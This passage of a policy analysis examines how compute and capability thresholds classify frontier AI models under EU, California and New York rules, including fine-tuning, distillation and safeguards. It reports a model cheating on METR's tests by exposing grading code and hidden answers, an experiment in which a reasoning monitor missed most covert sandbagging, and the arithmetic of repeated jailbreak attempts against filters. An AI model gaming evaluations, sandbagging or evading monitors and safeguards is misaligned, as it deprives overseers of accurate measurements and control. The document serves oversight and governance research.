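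If a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and then improves it fivefold by this measure, the model performs on those tasks like one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold of 10^25. Fine-tuning that used 1 percent as much compute as the original run would raise the official total only to 4.04 × 10^24, and prompts and agent software would not raise it at all. The compute presumption would not apply, so in practice the European Commission would probably have to find the model and designate it. In California, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and improved in the same way would stay outside SB 53.

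These estimates can overstate how much a technique helps. A gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make the model five times "bigger" in general, because learning to use a calculator, for example, mainly helps with sums. Researchers also tend to publish results for the benchmarks on which their technique does best. If extra training barely improves a particular score, almost any useful technique will appear equivalent to an enormous increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1,200,000 for one combination of techniques on a mathematics benchmark, and said some of these estimates seemed implausibly high. They also suspected that combining techniques yields less than the product of their separate gains.

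The figures are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since built some of these techniques, including step-by-step reasoning, into training. Multiplying a 2026 model's compute by 20 to allow for them would therefore be a mistake.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a newer paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) governance team, estimates that a model needs roughly 25 times as much computation per task when it is used to match one trained with ten times the compute. At the same rate, making up for a fivefold shortfall would take between nine and ten times as much. That is affordable for one attack, though expensive for a service with millions of customers. MIRI nevertheless concludes that this substitution does not completely undermine compute thresholds, because the benefit of extra computation per task eventually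 levels off and models with more training still score higher at any given budget. A compute threshold may therefore still identify the models most worth testing, but a model somewhat below it could be just as dangerous to someone targeted by a single patient attacker.

### When the model cheats

More effort does not always produce a better measurement. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates frontier models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

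The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The estimate depended mainly on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

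| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest depends on METR having caught the cheating, and it treats cheating as failure, even on tasks the model might have completed honestly. The highest credits the model with work it avoided, and is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

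No single way of scoring would suit every capability threshold. If the threshold concerns automating research, an answer that the model stole from the grader is poor evidence that it can do research. But getting hidden code out of a system is close to the ability that a cyberattack threshold covers, so marking it as failure could hide what the testers wanted to find. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the testers may have influenced the problem they then had to correct for.

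METR judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That judgement is reasonable but much less independent than a measurement would have been. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

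### The EU standard and what developers report

The EU's code of practice contains the most detailed public standard for elicitation. Appendix 3 (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods in a full risk assessment. A company's testing must at least match what realistic misusers could draw out of the model. It must also match how people are likely to use the model, including the tools and agent software around it. If other companies already build similar models into a type of product, the tests must cover that use too, unless the company can rule it out.

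Misusers and ordinary customers can require different tests. A misuser may remove a model's refusals, which few customers would try, while a large corporate customer may have better tools than most criminals. Testing Astra only in ARC Prize's Standard harness would probably not meet the requirement about expected use, because OpenAI says its own products keep the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. Models may also perform below their ability when they recognise a test, and the code requires methods that reduce this risk.

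Testers also need enough time, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. Testers should have the version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can look for bugs or refusals that artificially lower the scores. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. If the company can't find qualified ones, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

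In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, compared this standard with what eight developers had reported about recent models. Only three described any elicitation:

- Anthropic reported flexible token limits, prompts revised after studying failures, tools, and versions without safeguards for its tests on weapons.
- OpenAI reported 12 attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge, and also custom training and agent software, but did not specify which tests had used them.
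- Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests, along with tools and agent software. The comparison lists neither fine-tuning nor a version without safeguards for its model.

The comparison found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These companies may have done elicitation without reporting it, some of the models came out before the code, and Meta never signed the code. Still, a low score published with no account of the testing is very weak evidence that a model is below a threshold.

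Even the better reports mostly name techniques without saying how much effort went into them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 75 percent for how well its elicitation matched the efforts of likely attackers. The framework committed the developer to using fine-tuning, multi-agent systems and whatever tools worked best, scaled to the attackers' resources. But it didn't specify what resources the developer assumed attackers had, or how much compute the developer would spend on fine-tuning. "We used fine-tuning" could describe an afternoon's work or a million-dollar project, and an outsider needs to know which before accepting that the company has matched a realistic attacker.

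### When to stop, and who bears the doubt

Testers can always try another prompt, but they could stop when more effort no longer improves the result. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by raising the token limit until doing so no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. For example, when AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks with up to 100 million tokens, performance was still improving at the limit, and AISI expected it to keep improving.

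A flat curve isn't conclusive either. McFadyen and colleagues point out that time limits, caps on the number of steps and poor handling of long conversations can produce a plateau that has little to do with the model. Testers should therefore vary the set-up as well as the budget before concluding that they have found the model's limit.

Another option is to spend only as much on testing as the assumed attacker could spend, which is closer to the EU code's approach. This keeps testing affordable and avoids classifying a model by what would happen if someone spent a billion dollars on it. But computation gets cheaper, so a criminal group may later be able to afford an attack that only a state could afford this year, even if the model's weights don't change. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the tests and tighten access, but a developer can't take back a downloadable model and so has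 to allow for later attackers before releasing it.

Drafters could make a threshold less ambiguous by writing the testing conditions into it. The developers' thresholds described earlier specify a user and a kind of help, but no token budget or number of attempts. "Can complete this attack in at least one of 100 attempts, with 50 million tokens each" is much more definite than "can complete this attack". But it would go out of date sooner, and a developer might tune its model or safeguards to pass that one test. A rule could instead keep the general wording and require developers to report the whole curve, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend for safety tests.

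Wherever testers stop, some doubt remains about what the model might do if they tried harder. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures begin at a level of ability below the dangerous one. They cited an Anthropic policy from 2023 that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 percent of the time, and a threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks. The 10 percent bar is less cautious than it looks, because a model that just meets it would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65 percent of the time.

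Like precautionary classification, a buffer resolves uncertainty against the developer. The main objection is that it can penalise good testing. If two companies have equally capable models, the one that tests harder will report the higher score and may face stricter duties. Making the size of the buffer depend on the quality of the testing would reduce this problem. A company that had tried every elicitation method and found that scores no longer rose could use a small buffer, but one that stopped testing while scores were still rising would need a large one. The second company could then reduce its buffer by testing further.

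## Later training, fine-tuning and distillation: when a changed model is classified again

Test results describe a model as it was when tested, but developers keep changing models afterwards. The company that trained a model may continue reinforcement learning for months. If it has published the weights, anyone with enough chips can fine-tune them. A competitor can also train a smaller model on the original's answers. A rule therefore has to specify whether it covers the resulting model, whether someone must assess it again, and who must do so when an outsider made the change.

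Under European and American laws, whether a changed model is classified again depends mainly on the additional computation used to change it. This works fairly well when the original developer makes the change, because the totals are large and one company knows them all. It works much less well for outsiders, who can change a model a great deal with very little computing power.

### What the EU counts as training compute

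Because the EU treats everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as one model, the developer's later training adds to the total that counts towards the 10^25 FLOP presumption. As a general rule, the European Commission expects providers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines give these examples:

| Computation spent on | Counted? | Commission's reason |
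|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes | It contributes to the model's capabilities |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes | The developer needed all the samples to select the best |
| Training the weights that the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes | None stated |
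| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They only diagnose the model |
| Research experiments, including failed attempts at synthetic data | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | None stated |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No | None stated |

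Synthetic data is training data that a model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out the computation used to train a reward model, which is a separate model that scores outputs during reinforcement learning. The guidelines do not mention the main model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, but the computation for these should count under the general rule, since the model learns from them.

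Providers can estimate the total in two ways. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 50 percent utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The other method starts from the model's design. For some large language models of the "dense" kind, which use all their parameters for every token, the total is approximately

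*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't lower the total by switching to coarser arithmetic.

Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data and 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. No single stage reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. If the company planned all three stages from the start, it should notify the Commission before pre-training. If it decided on the reinforcement learning only later, its two-week notification period would start when it knew that the total would exceed the threshold.

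The result depends on the synthetic data, because without it the total is exactly 10^25 and the presumption applies only above that figure. Under the wording of the guidelines, the company could apparently avoid the presumption by publishing the data set. This incentive is odd but probably harmless, since other developers could benefit from the data.

An estimate need only be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. An estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 is compatible with a true total between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. A company that honestly estimated 9 × 10^24 might have used 1.17 × 10^25 and never notified anyone. The Commission allows this margin because providers often have to estimate before training is complete, and it expects them to document their assumptions. Near the threshold, classification can depend more on how the provider counts compute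 than on what the model can do.

It is also unclear whether training after release counts toward the threshold. Recital 111 of the Act describes the cumulative total as covering work intended to improve a model "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that reinforcement learning a year after release doesn't count. But the Commission tells providers in its guidelines to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle, which suggests that it does. The Commission's reading seems to fit the purpose of the rule better, because otherwise a company could release a model just below the threshold and do the rest of the training afterwards.

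### New assessments without a new classification

Further training doesn't change the classification of a model already in the systemic-risk category. The duty to reassess it depends on other triggers, mostly from the EU's code of practice and American disclosure rules.

| Source of the duty | Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, Measure 1.2 | Points that the company chooses, based for example on time, training compute or wider user access | Run lighter tests, and a fuller assessment if the results call for one |
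| EU code, Measure 7.6 | Reason to think that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for instance after further post-training; also six-monthly updates for the company's most capable models | Repeat the full risk assessment, except for parts that are still appropriate |
| EU code, Measure 1.3 | Twelve months after the model reaches the market, or earlier if the company has reason to doubt its safety framework | Reassess the framework and whether the company has followed it |
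| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Publish a transparency report |

A company has the most freedom in choosing its trigger points. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires a signatory to describe and justify them in its safety framework. They can depend on the stage of development, the compute available when the model runs, or the tools it can use. For example, a company might test a model each time it doubled the compute used for reinforcement learning, and again before giving the model access to a live network.

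The tests at these points can be automated and need not meet the code's standard for elicitation. This makes frequent testing practical, but a company then relies on the simpler tests to decide when to run the more thorough ones. If a quick test with a low token limit misses a cyber ability that appears only with a higher limit, the company might never run the full assessment that would have found it. A company can reduce this danger by setting the score that triggers further work well below the level that would worry it.

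The EU code requires risk assessment throughout a model's life, while the American reporting duty depends on release. Suppose a large developer gives a released model six more months of reinforcement learning and uses the result only internally. Under the EU code, the developer should be testing the model at the trigger points it has chosen. In California, the extra training does not by itself require a new transparency report, although the company's periodic summaries of internal risk may mention it. Even at release, the company decides what counts as "substantially modified". The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California on this point.

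Developers' own frameworks also leave much to judgement. OpenAI, for example, decides whether to test an update by asking whether it could plausibly reach a new threshold. This is sensible for a company that updates its products constantly, but the staff who judge an update to be minor also decide not to test it. A fixed interval, such as the code's six months, limits how long such a mistake can last.

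### The EU's one-third rule for outsiders

A downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original developer who modifies a model, becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

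Suppose a company publishes the weights of a dense model with 400 billion parameters, which it trained on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

so an outsider would have to use more than 1.2 × 10^25 to become a provider. A laboratory that fine-tunes the whole model on a billion tokens of specialised text uses

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP,

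which is 5,000 times less. With 128 chips like those in the Commission's example, at the same 50 percent utilisation, the laboratory could finish in about ten and a half hours. Reaching the line with the same chips would take six years.

When someone continues training all the weights of the same model, the number of parameters doesn't change, so the one-third rule sets the threshold at a third of the original training tokens, or 5 trillion in this case. The Commission intended the measure to be relative. The same amount of new data takes more computation on a large model than on a small one, so a single fixed threshold would treat the two unequally.

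Many developers keep their training compute secret. A modifier who can't be expected to know the original model's training compute, and can't estimate it, should use a fallback value instead. This value is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model is in the systemic-risk category, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

The fallback can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. A modifier who spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP on the 400-billion-parameter model would be well below the ordinary threshold but above the fallback. If a smaller model had taken 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the ordinary threshold would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 60 times the fallback that applies to it. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask for the original model's training compute, but its developer has no similar reason to disclose it. Modifiers can usually work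 out the figure themselves if the model has open weights and a published design.

**When several companies train the same weights.** If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The presumption would apply if the first company had done all the training. But the second company added compute equal to only 22 percent of the original, so by the rule of thumb it isn't a provider, and the first company's model remains below the threshold. Neither company would therefore have to notify the Commission.

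If the second company instead added 4 × 10^24, it would pass the one-third line and become the provider of a new model. Under the guidelines, a model's total includes the compute used to train any weights the developer starts from, so the new model's total would appear to be 1.3 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply. A chain of smaller modifications could pass the same total without any company reaching its own one-third line. The guidelines have no rule for adding up modifications by different companies.

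### Who modifies the model in fine-tuning through an API

A company can also offer fine-tuning through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software use its models. The customer uploads examples, the company trains an altered version on its own servers, and the customer uses that version without receiving the weights. It isn't obvious whether the company or the customer has modified the model.

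The European Commission would decide case by case, and suggests that an important factor may be who controls the weights. That would often be the original provider, which holds the altered weights and can delete them. The new version would then be part of the provider's existing model, so the one-third rule would not apply and the provider would have to take the version's risks into account. This seems reasonable, since the provider can inspect the customer's examples and test the new version before switching it on.

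The customer still chooses the training examples, and may have expertise in biology or cybersecurity that the provider lacks. A provider with thousands of such customers can't study every version closely, but it could set criteria for which ones to test, such as whether the training data includes material on dangerous pathogens.

If the company publishes the weights, control passes to whoever downloads them, and the original provider may never learn what that person does.

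### The duties of a modifier who becomes a provider

For ordinary general-purpose models, a modifier's duties cover only the change. It must document what it did, have a copyright policy for the data it used, and publish a summary of that data. It must also appoint a representative in the EU if it has no establishment there. It does not have to reconstruct how the original developer trained the model, which it often couldn't do.

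If the original model was in the systemic-risk category, the modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too, whatever it was modified to do. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. The guidelines do not limit these duties to the modification, and it is hard to see how they could, because a risk may come from the combination of an old ability and a new one.

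The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) treats the one-third figure as a general presumption, alongside a case-by-case assessment of whether a change is significant. A modifier below the one-third threshold therefore has a good argument that it isn't a provider, but could still be classified as one.

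### Third-party modification in California and New York

SB 53 has no one-third rule, and its definitions fit together poorly when one company trains a model and another changes it. In the text published by Counsel Stack, a frontier model's computation includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

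This wording does not require the preceding model to be the developer's own. If a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, the original run seems to count, which would make the fine-tuned version a frontier model from the start. But the duties in SB 53 apply to frontier *developers*, a term it defines more narrowly. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold.

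The more natural reading is that the start-up is not a frontier developer, because it used only a tiny fraction of that computing power itself. One could argue that it inherits the original total, since the definition refers back to a calculation that includes the original run. But then the condition about how much computing power the person used would add almost nothing to the requirement of having trained a frontier model, and courts generally try to give every part of a statute some effect.

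The narrower reading has several consequences:

- A start-up or a large bank can fine-tune an open-weight frontier model and sell access to the result without publishing a transparency report.
- If one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and another adds 4 × 10^25, the result exceeds 10^26 and may well be a frontier model, but neither company has used enough computation to be a frontier developer.
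- A company that has already trained its own frontier model *is* a frontier developer. If it releases a substantially modified version of someone else's, the reporting duty appears to apply, because the statute does not limit that duty to the company's own models.

New York's definitions use the same wording, so they raise the same problems. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. This is prudent because no court has yet chosen between the readings. New York's regulator could perhaps settle the question for that state by making a rule.

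California's count also differs from Europe's in what it includes. SB 53 mentions training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not generating synthetic data. If every stage in the earlier hypothetical example were ten times larger, the total by the European method would be 1.1 × 10^26. If California's count leaves out the synthetic data, the total would be exactly 10^26, which is not above the threshold.

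The original developer keeps some responsibility for what others do with its model. SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification, and "catastrophic risk" to include risks to which the developer's deployment materially contributes. A large developer that publishes weights should therefore consider foreseeable modifications in its risk assessment, although the law doesn't state this explicitly. New York's amended act preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for a harm.

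The final version of California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have made anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, the modified version would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer would have remained responsible for taking precautions against the harm the derivative might do.

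For an original model trained with just over 10^26 operations, SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 was close to the EU's threshold of one third of the original's compute, which would be 3.3 × 10^25. The gap would have widened for larger models. For an original trained with 10^27 operations, the EU's threshold would be 3.3 × 10^26, while SB 1047's would still have been 3 × 10^25, or 3 percent of the original's compute. SB 53 requires much less of the developers it covers, and it is less clear about which developers those are.

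### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the parent). The student can acquire much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the training compute, so any rule that uses compute as a proxy for capability can underestimate the student.

Under the EU guidelines, the student's total includes the computation used to generate private training data with the parent, but not the computation used to train the parent. Suppose a developer uses the 400-billion-parameter model above to generate 2 trillion tokens and trains a 30-billion-parameter student on them. Running a dense model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, compared with 6 in training.

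| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The parent writes the data | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| The student trains on it | 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| Student's total | | about 2.0 × 10^24 |

Generating the data takes more than four times as much computation as training the student. The total is still only a fifth of the EU threshold, but adding the parent's 3.6 × 10^25 would put it far above. If the student's developer bought the answers through an API, it might not know how large the parent was and could only guess at the largest item in its calculation.

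Excluding the parent's training compute is convenient because a developer outside the parent's company often can't find out how much was used. Counting it in full would also mean that any small model trained on a frontier model's answers could enter the systemic-risk category, however little it had learned. But excluding it makes the compute total least informative about a student that has learned a great deal. Even a student that matched the most advanced models could go unreported, like the efficiently trained model described earlier.

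The classification is less clear when a company distils its own model. A compressed copy made from the parent's weights looks like further development of the same model, and would keep the parent's classification. A student model trained from scratch in its own large pre-training run looks more like a new model with its own compute total. A company could describe much the same work either way.

Before it was amended, New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. At the 2024 prices cited earlier, about $7 million for 10^25 operations, $5 million would buy roughly 7 × 10^24. The clause could therefore have covered a distilled model trained with about a fourteenth of the computation needed to qualify as a frontier model.

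The distillation clause also had gaps. The original New York State Senate bill defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A smaller model that had learned only the larger model's virology might not have met that definition, which did not clearly cover reinforcement learning in which the larger model graded the smaller model's answers either. To apply the definition, a regulator would have needed to compare the two models and obtain evidence of how the developer got its training data.

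Cooley reports that the March 2026 amendments removed the clause. A distilled model is now a frontier model in New York only if its own compute count exceeds 10^26 operations.

### Cheap fine-tuning and the case for other triggers

The fine-tuning run in the earlier example used one five-thousandth of the computation that would make the developer a provider. Someone could use a run of that size to remove a model's refusals, or to train it on laboratory records that aren't in any public model's training data. The obvious objection to the one-third rule is that either change could affect the risk considerably without reaching any compute threshold.

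The Commission defends the rule partly because it limits the burden on the many European businesses that modify existing models instead of building their own. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that those who make only a small modification "should not be unduly burdened". A firm that adapts a model to answer questions about its insurance policies has neither the staff nor any good reason to test whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

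The European Commission holds that the original provider of a systemic-risk model can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk, so the modifier should assess it. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes and should include them in its own assessment. OpenAI did roughly this in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. One such study before release is more useful than thousands of weak ones by people who download the weights.

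The rule is fairly convincing for the removal of refusals. Everyone knows that outsiders will try it, and it reveals an ability the model already had, which the original classification should reflect. The argument is weaker for fine-tuning that adds an ability. Whether the original provider can foresee the result then depends much more on the data than on the amount of computation. For example, a provider can predict the effect of ordinary text on its model but not that of a small set of unpublished experimental results.

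The evidence is mixed on how often training that uses little compute adds a dangerous ability. OpenAI's extra cybersecurity training of gpt-oss achieved very little. But the tool training that Davidson and colleagues reviewed brought a large gain with about 0.1 percent of the original compute, less than 1/300 of the amount set by the one-third rule of thumb. That gain was on ordinary tasks and in an older model, so it shows that the rule can miss a large gain but doesn't show that dangerous gains are common.

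The foresight argument fails altogether if the original model was below the systemic-risk threshold, because its provider had no duty to assess systemic risks and a small modifier has none either. The Commission's underlying test partly addresses this problem. It is based on whether the change to the model's capabilities or systemic risk is *significant*, and compute is only an indication of that. The Commission could therefore treat a dangerous modification as significant even if it used little compute. But a modifier below the one-third compute threshold has no duty to notify, so the Commission would first have to hear about the modification from someone else.

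A capability-based trigger would require a new assessment when a change materially increased what the model could do, whatever the change cost. But the modifier would have to test the model to find out whether the trigger applied, and most modifiers can't run serious tests for weapons or cyber ability. A more practical version could depend on facts the modifier already knows, such as whether it deliberately removed safeguards, trained on specified kinds of hazardous data, and released the result to others. That would exempt the insurance firm and cover a group publishing a model specialised in virology. It would still be hard to enforce against anonymous people who share weights online.

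A law could also require the original developer to test how others might modify or build on the model. An early text of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have required a developer to describe how its tests assessed whether others could modify the model, combine it with other software or use it to create another foundation model in a dangerous way. This would have covered both fine-tuning and distillation before release, when the developer could still withhold the weights. The amended act has no equally explicit requirement.

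Proposals in Europe have focused on the main threshold rather than on modifications. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted that part of the code said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years, and urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold and to explore other thresholds based partly on capability. Raising the main threshold would also raise the fallback value for modifiers of systemic-risk models, which is a third of it.

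The Commission seems more likely to revise the compute threshold than to replace compute as the measure soon. Its priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had become a lower priority, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

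## One model, several releases: how safeguards and access limits count

A company can also change what customers get from a model without more training. It can apply a stricter filter, or exempt some customers from the filter after checking who they are. Developers of the most capable models now usually judge such releases in two steps. They first test what the model can do with its safeguards off to decide whether it has reached a capability threshold. They then test each release with its safeguards on and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable given who will use it.

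### Testing the ability, then the safeguards

The first step needs a model that will attempt the dangerous task, because refusals can hide what it knows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question test of the practical laboratory knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need. Astra scored 63 percent, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80 percent, but it had refused another 16 questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. That is an upper limit, because Astra would probably have got some of the 16 wrong. Even so, the 63 percent score would have been a poor reason to place the model below the threshold.

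Testers can avoid this problem by using a helpful-only version, but its abilities may differ slightly from those of the released model. OpenAI's helpful-only Astra scored 0.35 on a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, while the ordinary version scored 0.40. Anthropic did not directly compare its helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5 with the final one, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be similar. The helpful-only version sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Testing both versions and using the higher score, as OpenAI did for the protein test, is a sensible precaution.

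A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly 100 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it sandbagged in its real capability tests. But OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging.

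The second step needs evidence of how often the safeguards block prohibited requests, how hard they are to get around, and whether the company notices someone trying. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests allowed also fell, from 99 to 95.3 percent.

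An average refusal rate is little guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. If an attacker tried 20 jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 0.83.

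Developers therefore add further layers. Suppose, for illustration, that an external filter caught 99 percent of what got past the model. Each attempt would then have a 0.085 percent chance of success, and 20 attempts would have about a 1.7 percent chance of at least one success. With a thousand attempts, that chance would still be 57 percent, so a company also needs to spot and suspend suspicious accounts. These figures optimistically assume that the layers fail independently, but a disguised request that gets past the model may well get past the filter too. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its filters to reduce this overlap.

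Finding no jailbreak is also only as reassuring as the search was thorough. Four private organisations tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's hidden reasoning and the company's internal safety rules, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws). OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place for them.

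### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the predecessors of the Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 releases described earlier, also shared one set of weights. Anthropic assessed most questions about ability once for both and tested Fable 5's extra safeguards separately.

| What Anthropic assessed | Version it tested | Releases the result applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known weapons (CB-1) | An earlier helpful-only version | Both |
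| Replacing a leading specialist (CB-2) | Final Mythos 5 and the earlier helpful-only version | Both |
| Ability to automate AI research | Mythos 5 | Both |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) | Mainly Mythos 5 | Both |
| Cyber ability | Mythos 5 | Both, though Fable 5's filters block much of it |
| Strength of the added cyber filters | Fable 5 | Fable 5 |

Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold but was near it. Its strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, the model rarely produced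 new ideas and often continued with plans after identifying flaws in them.

It nevertheless gave Fable 5 new filters for advanced biology, so the classification alone did not determine the safeguards. This seems right for a close call, because a company can adjust its filters by degrees even though a threshold is either met or not.

Good safeguards can also make a company less careful about checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it may do this analysis in less detail when it already has the necessary mitigations, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment. This saves effort, but the missing detail would matter if Anthropic later loosened the filters or someone stole the weights.

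Stricter filters made the public release, Fable 5, safer against users who wanted a weapon, but wider access added risks from the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* argues that Fable 5's alignment will be similar to that of Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. Because many more organisations can use Fable 5, Anthropic also had to consider whether a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI companies or decisions inside major governments. It still judged the overall risk very low.

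Even a single release can handle risky requests differently depending on how users access it. In Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5 automatically switches to Claude Opus 4.8 for these requests. Through the API, it blocks them by default, but customers can choose to have another model answer.

Anthropic again made one judgement about biology for the 5.1 pair, finding that the shared model had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also offers a third product built on the same weights, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. Only vetted users can access Mythos 5.1 directly, but a much larger group can use some of its abilities through this narrower product.

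The system card is inconsistent about how restricted Mythos 5.1 is. One passage describes it as having "no safeguards", while others describe its safeguards as more permissive than Fable 5.1's. This matters for capability tests because any safeguard left on could lower the score.

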